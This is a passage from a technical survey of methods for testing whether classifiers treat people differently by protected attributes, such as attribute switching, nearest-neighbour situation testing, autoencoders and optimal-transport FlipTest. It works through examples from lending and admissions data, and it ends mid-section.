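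The results show that records can meet one level of realism but not another. For each of ten datasets, Saha and colleagues generated 1,000 records and counted those that broke a range in the original data, including the ranges tied to categories. AITEST produced none on nine of the datasets and 6 on the tenth. They also counted *density outliers*, records that lie unusually far from their nearest neighbours in the real data. AITEST produced 9 on census data and 6 on German credit data, but 916, 992 and 998 on three other datasets. Those three consist mostly of numerical measurements, so the missing links between numerical values are a likely cause. On the credit data, 815 of a neural generator's records broke a range, but only 23 were density outliers.

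AITEST's flip rates are harder to interpret. For real, held-out German credit applicants under a decision tree, one table in the paper gives a rate of 98% and another gives 1%. The two tables' rates add up to roughly 100% on each of the four datasets, which suggests that one table counts the pairs that did *not* flip. The experiment behind the first table also searched for more flips around each one it found, which could account for a difference.

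### Searching for flips

Random draws find flips slowly in a model that rarely produces them. Aequitas (2018) therefore added a second phase. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the tool first draws random records until it has found some flips, then makes small changes to the unprotected features of those records and tests the results. The idea is that a reasonably stable model treats similar records similarly, so flips should cluster.

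Later tools made the search less random. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) introduced SG, which approximates the model with a decision tree and finds entries that would send a record down an untested branch. On four benchmarks with a limit of 1,000 tests, an average of 43.9% of SG's tests found discrimination, compared with 25.2% without the directed part of the search. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) criticized Aequitas for using the same distribution of changes for every record, although different features matter for different people. Its tool, ADF, uses the network's gradients (how quickly the output changes with each input) to choose a direction for each record. This requires access to the model's internals, which an auditor who can only query the model doesn't have.

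*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2020) searches by imitating natural selection. It starts with random records that receive a different decision from the applicant's. In each generation, it keeps the records closest to the applicant, randomly alters some, swaps entries between others, and drops any that no longer change the decision. After many generations, it returns the closest remaining record, though it can't guarantee that no closer one exists.

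Users can fix some features and restrict others to a range. In one example, a model had classed a person as at high risk of diabetes. Without such limits, the search found that a body mass index of 10.1 instead of 35.3 would have changed the prediction, but no living adult could plausibly reach 10.1. With limits, it found a glucose level of 71 instead of 115. These constraints limit each feature separately, so they don't prevent strange combinations of values.

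CERTIFAI produces counterfactual explanations rather than records for audit pairs. To assess fairness, Sharma and colleagues compare groups by their *burden*, the average distance between a group's members and their nearest decision-changing records. Among people with unfavourable predictions in the census data, the burden was higher for those recorded as Black or "Other" than for the remaining groups. This doesn't show that changing anyone's race would have changed the model's decision. A bank that ignores sex could still impose a larger burden on women if lower pay leaves them further below its cut-off.

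### Latent Imitator

Xiao and colleagues wanted a search that would return natural records. Their tool starts from a *generator*, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers (the *latent vector* z) into an invented record. A second network learns to distinguish invented records from real ones, and the generator learns to produce records that the second network classifies as real. Small changes to z tend to produce records that still look real.

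The tool generates a million records, asks the audited model for a decision on each, and fits a flat boundary, w · z + b = 0, between latent vectors that lead to approval and those that lead to refusal. With w scaled to length 1, it can move any latent vector onto this boundary in one step:

z₀ = z − (w · z + b) w

Since the real boundary is unlikely to be flat, the tool also tries a point slightly to either side, z₀ + 0.3w and z₀ − 0.3w. It turns the three points back into records and switches the protected attribute in each until a switch changes the decision. A small change is most likely to alter the decision for people near the boundary.

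Xiao and colleagues compared Latent Imitator with six earlier tools, giving each an hour per test. They scored naturalness from 0 to 100% by how closely the columns, and the relationships between pairs of columns, matched the original data. These are some of the results for race on the census data, with a neural network as the audited model:

| Tool | Flips found | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 3,393 | 48.0% |
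| SG | 2,893 | 46.1% |
| ADF | 11,827 | 66.9% |
| Latent Imitator | 132,018 | 81.9% |

The natural records were also more useful for repairing the model. Retraining with Latent Imitator's records added to the training data reduced the flip share among real records from 16.3% to 8.6%. Retraining with records from ExpGA, another search tool, reduced it only to about 16%.

### Finding a flip and estimating a rate

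All four rows of the table concern the same dataset, attribute and kind of model, so the large differences between them come from the tools. So does the drop from 43.9% to 25.2% when SG ran without its directed search. A search concentrates on records where flips seem likely, and the share of its tests that succeed mostly reflects how well it finds them. That share does not measure how many applicants the model treats differently.

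A single flip found by a search is enough to refute a claim that the model never reacts to race. Finding no flips is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) makes this general point in contrasting testing with formal verification, since testing can find counter-examples to fairness but cannot prove a model fair. When Aequitas and SG found no flips in one type of model trained on the census data, Xiao and colleagues treated this as a failure of the tools rather than as evidence that the model was fair.

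Estimating how common flips are requires records that arrive in the same proportions as real applicants, or weights that restore those proportions. AITEST offers a mode that illustrates the problem. It divides the model's behaviour into the paths of a decision tree and generates equal numbers of records for each path. On the German credit data this reached all 149 paths of one model's tree, compared with 72 for the held-out applicants. That is good for discovering problems, but suppose that 90% of applicants follow a path where 1% of pairs flip, and 10% follow a path where 40% do. Equal numbers from each path give a flip rate of 20.5%, while the rate among applicants is

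0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%

An auditor who knows how many applicants follow each path can use those numbers as weights to make this correction, but a search that moves from one flip to the next usually doesn't provide them.

Sampling in proportion also gives meaning to a result of zero. If the true flip rate is p, the chance that n independent pairs contain no flip is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

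(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. An auditor who sees no flips in 1,000 pairs can therefore say that the rate is probably below 0.3%. At a bank with 200,000 applicants a year, a rate below 0.3% could still affect almost 600 people annually. Themis's margin of error doesn't help here, because it is zero when p = 0, however few records the tool has drawn.

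The bound applies only to the population the auditor sampled from and the kind of counterfactual record they built. A thousand pairs without a flip under attribute switching would provide no evidence about the adjusted comparator, or about a model that has no input for the protected attribute.

### The second record

Themis, Aequitas, AITEST and Latent Imitator all create the counterfactual record by switching the attribute. The last two do a good deal to make the first record natural but nothing to make the second one natural. Dahal and colleagues make the same criticism of natural test generation in general. Latent Imitator's naturalness score doesn't reveal the problem because it is computed only on the first record of each pair.

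Xiao and colleagues justify switching protected attributes by reporting that these attributes correlate only weakly with the other columns, 0.09 on average for the census data. An average over a dozen columns can easily hide one near-certain link, such as the one between being male and being a "Husband". They also used a rank correlation, which for unordered categories depends on how the categories were arbitrarily numbered.

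How much an unnatural second record matters depends on the comparator. An auditor who wants all else equal may accept a rare one. If few women work as roofers, a female roofer is still a possible applicant, and she is the right person to compare with a male roofer when testing for direct discrimination. The record becomes a problem when its combination of features is impossible, or so rare that the model had no examples to learn from. If the auditor wants an adjusted comparator, switching only the attribute produces the wrong record wherever that attribute affects other features.

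Even when every pair is possible, the flip rate depends on which group supplies the first record. Suppose switching the recorded sex changes a model's decision for applicants in the building trades and no one else, and these trades make up 10% of male applicants and 1% of female ones. The flip rate is then 10% starting from men's records and 1% starting from women's. Each figure is correct for its own population, so an audit should report them separately.

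Chen and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to spring 2023, list generating natural test inputs among the field's open problems. They found no guarantee that the records existing techniques generate are legitimate or natural, and they doubt that switching the attribute alone is enough. Their examples of what can go wrong include a loan to a 10-year-old. They also call for automatic ways to measure naturalness.

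Newer tools change more than the protected attribute. RULER (2022), which the survey describes, also lets the other features vary within a small range. A flipped decision may therefore be due to these small changes rather than the protected attribute, which an auditor could check by making the same changes without switching the attribute. TabChange goes further by adjusting only the features related to the attribute.

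A simpler measure, which works with any of these tools, is to run the rules on the second record as well and report how many pairs fail. Dropping those pairs removes the impossible people but also narrows the audit. If 40% of the pairs failed, the audit would have a flip rate for only the other 60% of applicants.

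## Nearest-neighbour matching with real people

In nearest-neighbour matching, the auditor finds a woman's counterpart by searching the data for a man who resembles her, instead of switching the sex in her file. Because he is a real person, his combination of features must be possible, and nobody has to write rules about husbands or years of work experience to ensure it. The data often already contain a decision about him, in which case the auditor doesn't need to query the model. However, he will usually also differ from her in ways that have nothing to do with sex.

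### Situation testing

*Situation testing* is a legal method that compares pairs of similar people who differ only in a protected attribute. In *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, Thanh, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) turned it into a search through past decisions for the k records closest to a given one, called its k nearest neighbours (k-NN). Before training a classifier, they also cleaned the training data by changing the decisions in the records the search had flagged.

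For a woman who may have a complaint against a bank, the search has four steps.

1. Find the k women most similar to her. They form the *control group*.
2. Find the k men most similar to her. They form the *test group*.
3. Calculate the share of each group that the bank rejected, p_c for the control group and p_t for the test group.
4. Flag her case if the difference, Δp = p_c − p_t, exceeds a tolerance, which is usually zero.

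An audit pair needs only one similar man, but Alvarez and Ruggieri prefer groups because a single comparison might be an exception, and courts often want evidence of a pattern. They give 30 as a common group size in situation tests done without algorithms.

"Most similar" needs a definition that can handle salaries and occupations at once. The usual choice is *Gower's distance*, which averages a separate distance for each of the m unprotected columns:

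d(x, x′) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

For a numerical column, dᵢ is the difference between the two values divided by the column's range (its largest value minus its smallest). For a categorical column, dᵢ is 0 if the values are the same and 1 if they differ.

This gives categories a lot of weight. Suppose the columns are salary, age and occupation, and salaries span a range of 200,000. A nurse and a paramedic of the same age and salary are 1/3 apart. Two nurses of the same age whose salaries differ by 100,000 are only 0.5/3, or about 0.17, apart, so the search would match a nurse with the other nurse rather than the paramedic. Adding one applicant with a salary of two million would make salary differences between the other applicants count for about a tenth as much.

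*From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) lists the need to define a distance as one drawback of individual fairness, and points to work by Lenders and Calders, who learn a weight for each feature from data. This removes one arbitrary choice, but if the data record past decisions, the weights may reflect the practice under investigation.

### A confidence interval for one person

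With 15 people in each group, some difference in rejection rates could easily be chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore calculate a lower bound for Δp. With n people in each group, it is

Δp − z × √((p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / n)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. There is no upper bound, because the claim is only that women fare worse.

One woman in their simulated loan data has a control group of 16, made up of herself and 15 neighbours. The bank rejected 13 of them, or 0.81, and nobody in her test group of 16. The lower bound is

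0.81 − 1.645 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 16) = 0.81 − 0.16 = 0.65

Since 0.65 is above zero, her case is statistically significant.

The formula is unreliable at the extremes. If the bank had rejected all 16 women, the bound would be exactly 1.00, which implies no uncertainty despite the small sample. Alvarez and Ruggieri point readers to exact methods for small groups. More seriously, the formula uses only the decisions, so it doesn't account for whether the men earn more than the women they are supposed to match.

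### Cases that come from inexact matches

The simulation has 5,000 applicants, of whom 1,712 are women. Under the rule described earlier, the bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds 225,000. With k = 15, situation testing flags 55 women, and 44 of these cases are statistically significant.

This is odd, because the bank's rule doesn't use sex. If every woman in a control group had an exact male match in the test group, Δp would be zero. All 55 cases must therefore come from men who differ from the women in salary or balance.

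The averages that Alvarez and Ruggieri report for these cases support this. The control groups have an average salary of 94,372 and an average balance of 26,093, which gives a score of about 224,800 under the bank's rule, just below the cut-off. The matched men average 96,182 and 26,347, which gives about 227,900, just above it. The bank rejected 59% of the women and 15% of the men. The salaries differ by less than 2%, so these are good matches by ordinary standards, but a difference that small can still change the decision close to a cut-off.

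As expected, mismatches also occur in the other direction. When Alvarez and Ruggieri ran the test in reverse, they found 45 women whom the bank seemed to *favour*, in data where being a woman only ever costs money. They suggest that this casts further doubt on the all-else-equal comparison, but a simpler explanation is that the people being compared differed in other ways. Attribute switching, which holds everything else fixed, would have found no cases in either direction. Checking the confidence interval doesn't solve the problem, because 41 of the 45 cases passed that check.

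*Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, by Zhang, Wu and Wu, brought causal inference to the method, though Alvarez and Ruggieri still class their version as an all-else-equal comparison. An auditor who can query the model can check for direct discrimination more easily by finding a matched man, switching the sex in his record and resubmitting it. If the bank still approves him, his recorded sex doesn't explain why he was approved and the complainant wasn't.

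### Searching around the adjusted comparator

Alvarez and Ruggieri's own method, *counterfactual situation testing*, uses the same control group as before. For the test group, the auditor uses the structural causal model to calculate the woman's adjusted record, then finds the k real men closest to it. The people within each group resemble one another, but the two groups may differ considerably.

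There are two versions. One counts only the neighbours' decisions, and the other adds the woman and her adjusted record to their respective groups (so n = k + 1). This table gives the number of women flagged in the loan simulation, with the reversed test in the second row:

| Method | k = 15 | k = 50 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 | 84 | 204 |
| Situation testing, women "favoured" | 45 | 77 | 159 |
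| Counterfactual situation testing, neighbours only | 288 | 342 | 534 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, centres included | 420 | 453 | 557 |
| Counterfactual fairness (adjusted record alone) | 376 | 376 | 376 |

The 288 cases include all 55 that situation testing found. The other 233 are mostly women further below the cut-off. Their control groups and the men closest to their original records both average about 210,000 points, so the bank rejected nearly everyone in both groups. The men closest to their adjusted records average about 240,000 points, and the bank rejected only 5% of them.

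The method that found 288 cases is not necessarily more accurate than the one that found 55. Alvarez and Ruggieri generated the data with equations that penalise women, then gave those equations to their method. A method would also find more cases if it started every woman's second search 15,000 higher up the salary scale for no reason. The closest figure to a correct answer here is 376, the number of women whose outcome changes when the auditor submits their adjusted records directly. The neighbours-only version of counterfactual situation testing misses at least 88 of them.

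One woman's case in the paper shows how this happens. The bank rejected all 16 people in her control group. In her test group, it approved her adjusted record and rejected the 15 real men around it. An auditor who trusts the equations should go by the adjusted record and ignore the neighbours, because the bank's decision on that record already shows how it would treat her as a man. If the auditor thinks the salary penalty might be off by a few thousand, the 15 rejections are a useful warning. But if the penalty is off by 15,000, all the neighbours will have been chosen around the wrong salary, and their outcomes will still agree with one another.

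The version that includes the centres has 420 cases, made up of the 376 women who flip and 44 who don't. In all 44, the test group contains no rejections, so the bank approved the adjusted record. Since these women don't flip, the bank must have approved them too. Alvarez and Ruggieri count them as evidence that a model can be counterfactually fair and still discriminate, because women close to them were rejected. Those rejections may be evidence about the other women, but it's hard to see what complaint a woman whose loan was approved would have.

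As k grows, the groups take in people who are less like the complainant, until they include every woman and every man. Δp is then the gap between the two groups' rejection rates, which is what statistical parity measures. At k = 250, the neighbours-only version flags 534 women, at least 158 more than would flip. A small k makes Δp coarse. At k = 15, Δp changes in steps of 1/15, so raising the tolerance from zero to five percentage points doesn't change the counts of 55 and 288.

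### The law school applicants

Alvarez and Ruggieri repeated the comparison on the survey of US law students, using the imaginary admissions rule described earlier. With k = 15, situation testing flagged 33 non-white applicants, while counterfactual situation testing using only neighbours flagged 256. For sex, the two methods flagged 77 and 78 women respectively.

The adjustment is about two points for race but less than 0.2 for sex, which probably explains most of this contrast. For a woman, both searches therefore start from nearly the same place. Since the rule uses neither race nor sex, the 33 and the 77 must again come from inexact matches. The rule and the causal model are hypothetical, so these counts don't show how many real applicants a law school treated unfairly.

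Alvarez and Ruggieri used the same data to test a legal worry about people who belong to two protected groups. Legal scholars distinguish *multiple* discrimination, in which a non-white woman suffers separately as a woman and as a non-white person, from *intersectional* discrimination, in which she suffers as a non-white woman. According to the paper, non-discrimination law recognises only multiple discrimination. Using the neighbours-only method, they found 8 cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination.

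For the women who appeared only in the intersectional test, the average rejection rates were 93% against 23% when the researchers adjusted for race, 96% against 94% for sex, and 93% against 1% for both together. Requiring a separate gap for sex therefore excludes most of them. The researchers acknowledge that this follows partly from the definitions, because one test requires two separate gaps and the other only one. The exclusion still matters to a claimant, who would lose her case under the stricter definition because one of the two attributes accounted for most of the gap.

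### Matching people with the same label

Counterfactual situation testing needs a causal model. Popoola and Sheppard proposed a way to match without one, for use in lending. Their *label-stratified matching* uses the outcome recorded in the training data, the *label* y, such as whether the borrower was a good credit risk. A person's counterpart is the nearest member of the other group with the same label:

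x̃ = the record xᵢ that minimises ‖x_F − (xᵢ)_F‖, among those with aᵢ ≠ a and yᵢ = y

Here F is a set of "financial" features, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance after rescaling each feature to the same spread.

The algorithm divides the data into four parts, one for each combination of label and group. It builds a search index for each part, then finds each person's nearest neighbour among people with the same label in the other group. If the neighbour is further away than a chosen cut-off, the person stays unmatched. Otherwise the algorithm returns the neighbour's whole record, including the features it didn't use for matching.

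Popoola and Sheppard use these pairs mainly to compare the reasons for the model's decisions, not just the decisions. They calculate how much each feature contributed to each person's output, relative to a common baseline, and scale each person's vector of contributions to length 1. The pair's score is half the distance between the two vectors, from 0 (the same reasons) to 1 (opposite reasons). On German credit data, an ordinary neural network scored 0.56 on average, and 68% of people received the same decision as their match for different reasons. Training designed to reduce the score lowered these figures to 0.21 and 17%. On 2024 mortgage applications, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.16 in the paper's results table, though its text gives 0.26.

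The training reduces the same quantity that the researchers then measure, so we should expect an improvement. The score can also be high for a model that treats everyone alike. For example, a model might add income and savings and have no information about sex. Suppose a woman is 0.2 standard deviations above the baseline in income and 0.1 in savings, and her match is 0.1 above it in income and 0.2 in savings. Their contributions are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). Scaled to length 1, these become (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), which are 0.63 apart and give a score of 0.32. Popoola and Sheppard accept that imperfect matches leave some residual score, but they say match quality limits it. For people near the baseline, as in this example, even a very close match leaves a large residual score.

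### Whether the label and the features are fair

Popoola and Sheppard match on the label so that both people are equally creditworthy and any remaining difference comes from the model. This works only if the label measures creditworthiness. If it records past approvals instead, matching on it can hide bias in those approvals. Suppose the lender used to approve men with a credit score of at least 600 and women with at least 650. A woman who scored 630 is labelled "refused", so her match must be a refused man, and all refused men scored below 600. A new model that copies the old rule exactly would refuse both of them, so the pair wouldn't flip. Without the label condition, her match would be a man who also scored 630. The model would approve him, and the auditor would see the flip.

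Repayment would be a better label, but Popoola and Sheppard note that lenders observe it only for people they approved. A new applicant has no outcome of either kind, so the method can't match them.

The choice of financial features is just as important. A feature qualifies if it reflects ability to repay, fair-lending rules permit it, and it isn't a strong proxy for the protected attribute. For the mortgage data, Popoola and Sheppard chose the applicant's income and debts, the size and length of the loan, the property's value, and the loan-to-value ratio, which seems reasonable for an all-else-equal comparison. For the German data, the list includes age, which was the protected attribute in the TabChange experiment. For the census income data, they include occupation but leave out education as a possible proxy for sex, even though they warn elsewhere that some occupations are demographically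 unbalanced. Using education instead of occupation would give different matches and a different result. They acknowledge that the list is partly subjective.

Features left off the list also cause trouble, because the matched person may have different values for them and the model may use those values. Suppose half of all men and half of all women have a degree, regardless of their finances, and the model approves borderline applicants only if they have one. In half the pairs of borderline applicants, either the woman or her match will have a degree but not both, so the decision will flip. Only the man gets the loan in a quarter of these borderline pairs, and only the woman does in another quarter, even though sex is unrelated to degrees and to anything the model does.

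### People with no match

A distance cut-off prevents poor matches by dropping people who have no close counterpart in the other group. The number dropped depends on *overlap*, the condition that people with similar features exist in both groups. Where men and women do different jobs, or Black and white borrowers live in different places, many people have no close counterpart. Close counterparts become scarcer with every added column, as a later section explains.

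Situation testing can use a maximum distance as well. Without one, both methods always return a match, however poor. In the loan simulation, an average salary gap of about 1,800 and a small gap in balance were enough to produce false cases near the bank's cut-off. Someone 100,000 points below the cut-off could have a much worse match without any effect. One fixed distance is therefore too loose for people near the cut-off and needlessly strict for people far from it.

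Suppose an audit starts with 1,000 women, finds acceptable matches for 700 and sees 28 flips. The flip rate among matched women is 4%. If none of the other 300 would have flipped, the rate for all 1,000 is 2.8%, and if all of them would have, it is 32.8%. The true rate is probably far below 32.8%, but the data can't rule that figure out, and the unmatched women probably differ from the rest. For instance, they may work in occupations with hardly any men, where a model has had little chance to learn to treat the two sexes alike. An audit should at least report how many people it left out and what they have in common. Popoola and Sheppard's algorithm keeps track of unmatched people, but their paper gives neither the cut-off they used nor the number left unmatched.

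### Flip tests in audit software

Nearest-neighbour matching has also reached commercial software. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* documents a version from Amazon's cloud-computing business. (The *FlipTest* of Black and colleagues is a different method, despite the name.) The software finds the nearest neighbours of each member of the disadvantaged group among members of the other group, and computes

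FT = (F⁺ − F⁻) / n

F⁺ is the number of people with an unfavourable decision whose neighbours received a favourable one, F⁻ is the number in the opposite situation, and n is the size of the disadvantaged group.

Subtracting the two counts correctly gives zero in the example with the degrees, because flips in the two directions cancel. But a model that rejects 100 women in one trade because they are women and approves 100 women in another for the same reason also scores zero, so an auditor should look at F⁺ and F⁻ separately before subtracting.

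AWS closed Clarify, its tool for measuring bias, to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it. AWS advises others to calculate the bias measures themselves from each group's counts of correct and incorrect predictions. Those counts aren't enough for the flip test, which needs individual records and a neighbour search.

Small datasets make any such search unreliable, because the nearest person may be far away. De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022), in *ComplAI*, tried to fix this by adding invented people. For each real record, their tool finds the nearest real record that received a different decision, then mixes values from the two until it has a closer record that still gets a different decision. It adds these to the data and runs the flip test on the enlarged set. (The tool handles only labelled tables, so it can't be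 used on text.)

When the tool added records to data on 890 Titanic passengers, the flip-test fairness score, where 1 is best, rose from 0.29 to 0.59. On three other datasets it rose by 0.01 to 0.05. De and colleagues regard the new scores as more reliable because the neighbours are closer. However, the added records are counterfactual explanations, and the tool selected each one because it changed the decision.

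This has a predictable effect on the group figures in the same experiment. If a share r of a group's real members have a favourable prediction, then a share 1 − r of the records added for them do. With one addition per person, the favourable share in the enlarged group is

(r + (1 − r)) / 2 = 1/2

whatever r was. The paper's figures fit this well. For the Titanic passengers, they were 0.08 for men and 0.82 for women on the real data, and 0.48 and 0.50 after the additions. On three of the four datasets, every group ended up between 0.48 and 0.56. The model hadn't changed, but the additions had removed almost all of the difference between men and women.

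The tool also discards any added record in which its search changed the person's sex. An auditor would want to keep such a record if changing the person's sex helped to change the decision.

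## Learned generators and optimal transport

An auditor can learn a function from the data that converts any woman's record into a man's, without searching for a real male match or writing down causal equations. Some methods compress her record into a code and rebuild it as a man's. Others map one group onto the other so that the women's converted records, taken together, look like the real men's.

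### Encoding a record and rebuilding it

A *conditional variational autoencoder* consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a record and its attribute value and produces a short list of numbers, the *code* z. The decoder takes the code and an attribute value and tries to rebuild the record. In the version on the project page *Generating Counterfactuals for Causal Fairness*, training minimises

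(rebuilding error) / σ² + (distance of the codes from a standard bell curve)

where σ is a setting that determines how much accurate rebuilding counts.

To create a counterfactual record, an auditor encodes a woman's record with the label "female" to get a code z, then decodes z with the label "male". This imitates abduction, action and prediction, with z in place of the unobserved background factors. The auditor doesn't have to write down equations, but the method still assumes that nothing else in the data causes the protected attribute and that the background factors are independent of it.

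The code should hold everything about the woman except her sex, and accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee that. In the imaginary society of the loan example, being a woman (A = 1) lowers a person's salary by 15,000. Suppose the two networks have learned

code = salary + k × 15,000 × A

rebuilt salary = code − k × 15,000 × A

Every value of k rebuilds every salary perfectly. But if the auditor decodes the woman on 90,000 as a man, her salary becomes 90,000 when k = 0, 105,000 when k = 1 and 120,000 when k = 2. The right answer is 105,000, and k = 1 is the only value at which women's and men's codes have the same distribution. At any other value, the code still contains information about sex, and the change in salary is too small or too large. The bell-curve term pushes the two groups' codes towards the same distribution, but training trades it off against rebuilding error, so the codes can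 still contain some information about sex.

A further problem arises when the data have many columns. The decoder receives a code typical of a woman along with an instruction to generate a man. That combination never occurred in training, so the decoder may alter columns unrelated to sex. Dahal and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's unnecessary changes to the information about sex left in the code.

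### Tests against known counterfactuals

In real data, nobody can compare a counterfactual record with the truth. Majumdar (2021), in *On Computing Counterfactuals for Causal Fairness*, therefore used data generated from known causal models, which supply each person's true counterfactual. Two datasets were fully simulated. The other two followed published causal models of law school admissions and of COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The table gives the average absolute error when each method changed people's race from Black to white. (FlipTest, explained below, uses optimal transport.)

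| Data | Correct causal model | Linear causal model | FlipTest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, non-linear | 0.0035 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Simulated, non-additive | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| Law school | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS | 0.035 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The autoencoder came closer than FlipTest on all four datasets. It also did at least as well as a causal model that assumed linear relationships. On the law school data, even the correct model had an error of 0.27, probably because grades and a test score don't fully determine the hidden "knowledge" variable behind them.

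Majumdar also trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from the codes alone. Replacing a student's record with its true counterfactual changed this model's prediction by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.58 for a model that used the original features without race. The codes therefore held little usable information about race in this test. But the causal models used in these tests satisfy the autoencoder's assumptions, so the good results don't show how well it works when those assumptions fail.

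*Counterfactual Data Generation using VAEs*, an earlier presentation by Majumdar, Lahoti and colleagues (2020), applied the method to real census data. An income classifier predicted high earnings for 25.34% of men but 6.32% of their female counterfactuals, so the prediction must have changed for at least 19% of the men. Without the true counterfactuals, we cannot tell how much of that drop comes from errors in the generated ones.

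### TabChange

Dahal and colleagues built TabChange to avoid needless changes. It first asks whether the other features need adjusting at all, using *mutual information*, which measures how much one column reveals about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. It is 0 if the columns are independent and at most ln 2, about 0.69, if A has two values. When the protected attribute scores no more than 0.1 with any other column, TabChange switches only that attribute. In the COMPAS data, race scores at most 0.02, so TabChange switches only race. In the census data, sex scores 0.27 with family role, so TabChange also adjusts the rest of the record.

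Mutual information can be low even for a link that always holds, if it concerns few people. Suppose half the people in a dataset are women and 4% of the women are pregnant. No man is pregnant, yet the mutual information between sex and pregnancy is only 0.014. If no other column scored above 0.1, TabChange would produce pregnant men.

For strong relationships, TabChange trains an encoder and decoder with a third network, the *discriminator*, which learns to predict the protected attribute from the code. The encoder learns to produce codes that prevent this prediction. In the salary example, any k other than 1 would make one group's codes higher on average, and the discriminator could use that difference. This training makes the codes independent of sex, which is not quite the same as removing the effects of sex. If the men in the data happen to be older, a woman's exact age carries some information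 about her sex, so the encoder has to obscure her age, and her counterfactual as a man may be older.

The researchers compared TabChange with a conditional autoencoder and a diffusion model on six real datasets and one synthetic one, each with 1,000 to 30,160 records. Their main score, the *valid counterfactual rate*, is the share of test records for which a method returns a natural record and no other method returns a natural one closer to the original. TabChange had the highest rate in 8 of 11 tests that changed one attribute and in 3 of 4 that changed two.

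In five of those eight wins, TabChange only switched the attribute. It used adversarial editing in the six tests below and won three of them.

| Data and attribute | Autoencoder | Diffusion model | TabChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 32.8% | 4.8% | 63.9% |
| NLSB (includes height and weight), sex | 28.6% | 2.3% | 69.5% |
| Synthetic data, sex | 32.2% | 24.7% | 44.1% |
| Synthetic data, race | 49.5% | 26.1% | 26.8% |
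| Bank marketing, age | 11.0% | 85.3% | 3.8% |
| Public health coverage, sex | 97.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Two of the three wins with two attributes also came from plain switching. The score favours switching because it changes a record as little as possible, so a switched record wins whenever it is natural. When changing sex in the German credit data, TabChange won even though it produced natural records for only 45% of applicants, compared with 85% for the autoencoder. The earlier figures for age follow the same pattern. An auditor who needs a usable pair for as many applicants as possible would prefer the autoencoder there.

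In these tests, a record is "natural" if it obeys rules that an algorithm derived from values that often occur together in the same dataset. On the credit data, this standard conflicts with TabChange's first step. Age and sex score at most 0.04 with any other column, so TabChange left all other columns unchanged, yet more than half the switched records broke the rules. Either TabChange's threshold misses real links or some of the rules are coincidences, which is quite possible with 20 columns and 1,000 records.

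The rules also can't show whether a natural record describes the right person. In the loan society, the woman who earns 90,000 would have earned 105,000 as a man. Another method that returned 92,000 would probably break no rule. Its record would be closer to hers, so the correct answer would count as invalid.

### Optimal transport by hand

Suppose three women with salaries of 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 apply to a bank, as do three men with salaries of 52,000, 66,000 and 80,000. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs the first two women with the man on 52,000 and the third with the man on 66,000, leaving the man on 80,000 unmatched.

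*Optimal transport* pairs the groups as wholes. Here it must use each man exactly once, and it chooses the pairing with the lowest total cost. If the cost of a pair is the squared difference in salary (in thousands), the six possible pairings are:

| Match for 40,000 | Match for 50,000 | Match for 60,000 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52,000 | 66,000 | 80,000 | 144 + 256 + 400 = 800 |
| 52,000 | 80,000 | 66,000 | 144 + 900 + 36 = 1,080 |
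| 66,000 | 52,000 | 80,000 | 676 + 4 + 400 = 1,080 |
| 66,000 | 80,000 | 52,000 | 676 + 900 + 64 = 1,640 |
| 80,000 | 52,000 | 66,000 | 1,600 + 4 + 36 = 1,640 |
| 80,000 | 66,000 | 52,000 | 1,600 + 256 + 64 = 1,920 |

The optimal pairing matches the lowest-paid woman with the lowest-paid man, and so on up. With a single feature and this cost function, transport always preserves rank. If the bank approves anyone earning at least 58,000, nearest-neighbour matching finds no flips. Transport finds one, because the bank refuses the woman earning 50,000 and approves her counterpart earning 66,000. In effect, transport adjusts for the whole salary gap between the groups.

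In general, for two groups S and S′ of n people each, transport looks for the one-to-one pairing f that minimises

(1/n) Σ c(x, f(x))

where c(x, x′) is the cost of pairing x with x′. With several features there is no single ranking to preserve, but the result can still look sensible. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, estimated a map from the heights and weights of 247 men to those of 260 women. It turned "Bob", who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, into a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. Attribute switching would have produced a woman of 190 cm.

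### FlipTest

Exact pairing is slow on large datasets and gives no answer for people outside the sample. Black and colleagues therefore train a generator G, a network that turns a woman's record into an invented man's, to minimise

(1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x))

D is a second network that learns to give low scores to records resembling real men's. The first term rewards realistic output, and the second penalises moving far from the woman's own record, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. The cost function c adds up the differences across all features and squares the total. A generator that minimises this loss while reproducing the men's records exactly is provably an exact optimal transport map. In practice, generators only approximate such a map, but they were more stable than exact pairing in an experiment covered in the next section.

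FlipTest then collects the flips into two *flipsets*. The positive flipset, F⁺, contains the women with a favourable decision whose counterparts get an unfavourable one. The negative flipset, F⁻, contains the women in the opposite position. Under exact one-to-one pairing,

|F⁻| − |F⁺| = (men approved) − (women approved)

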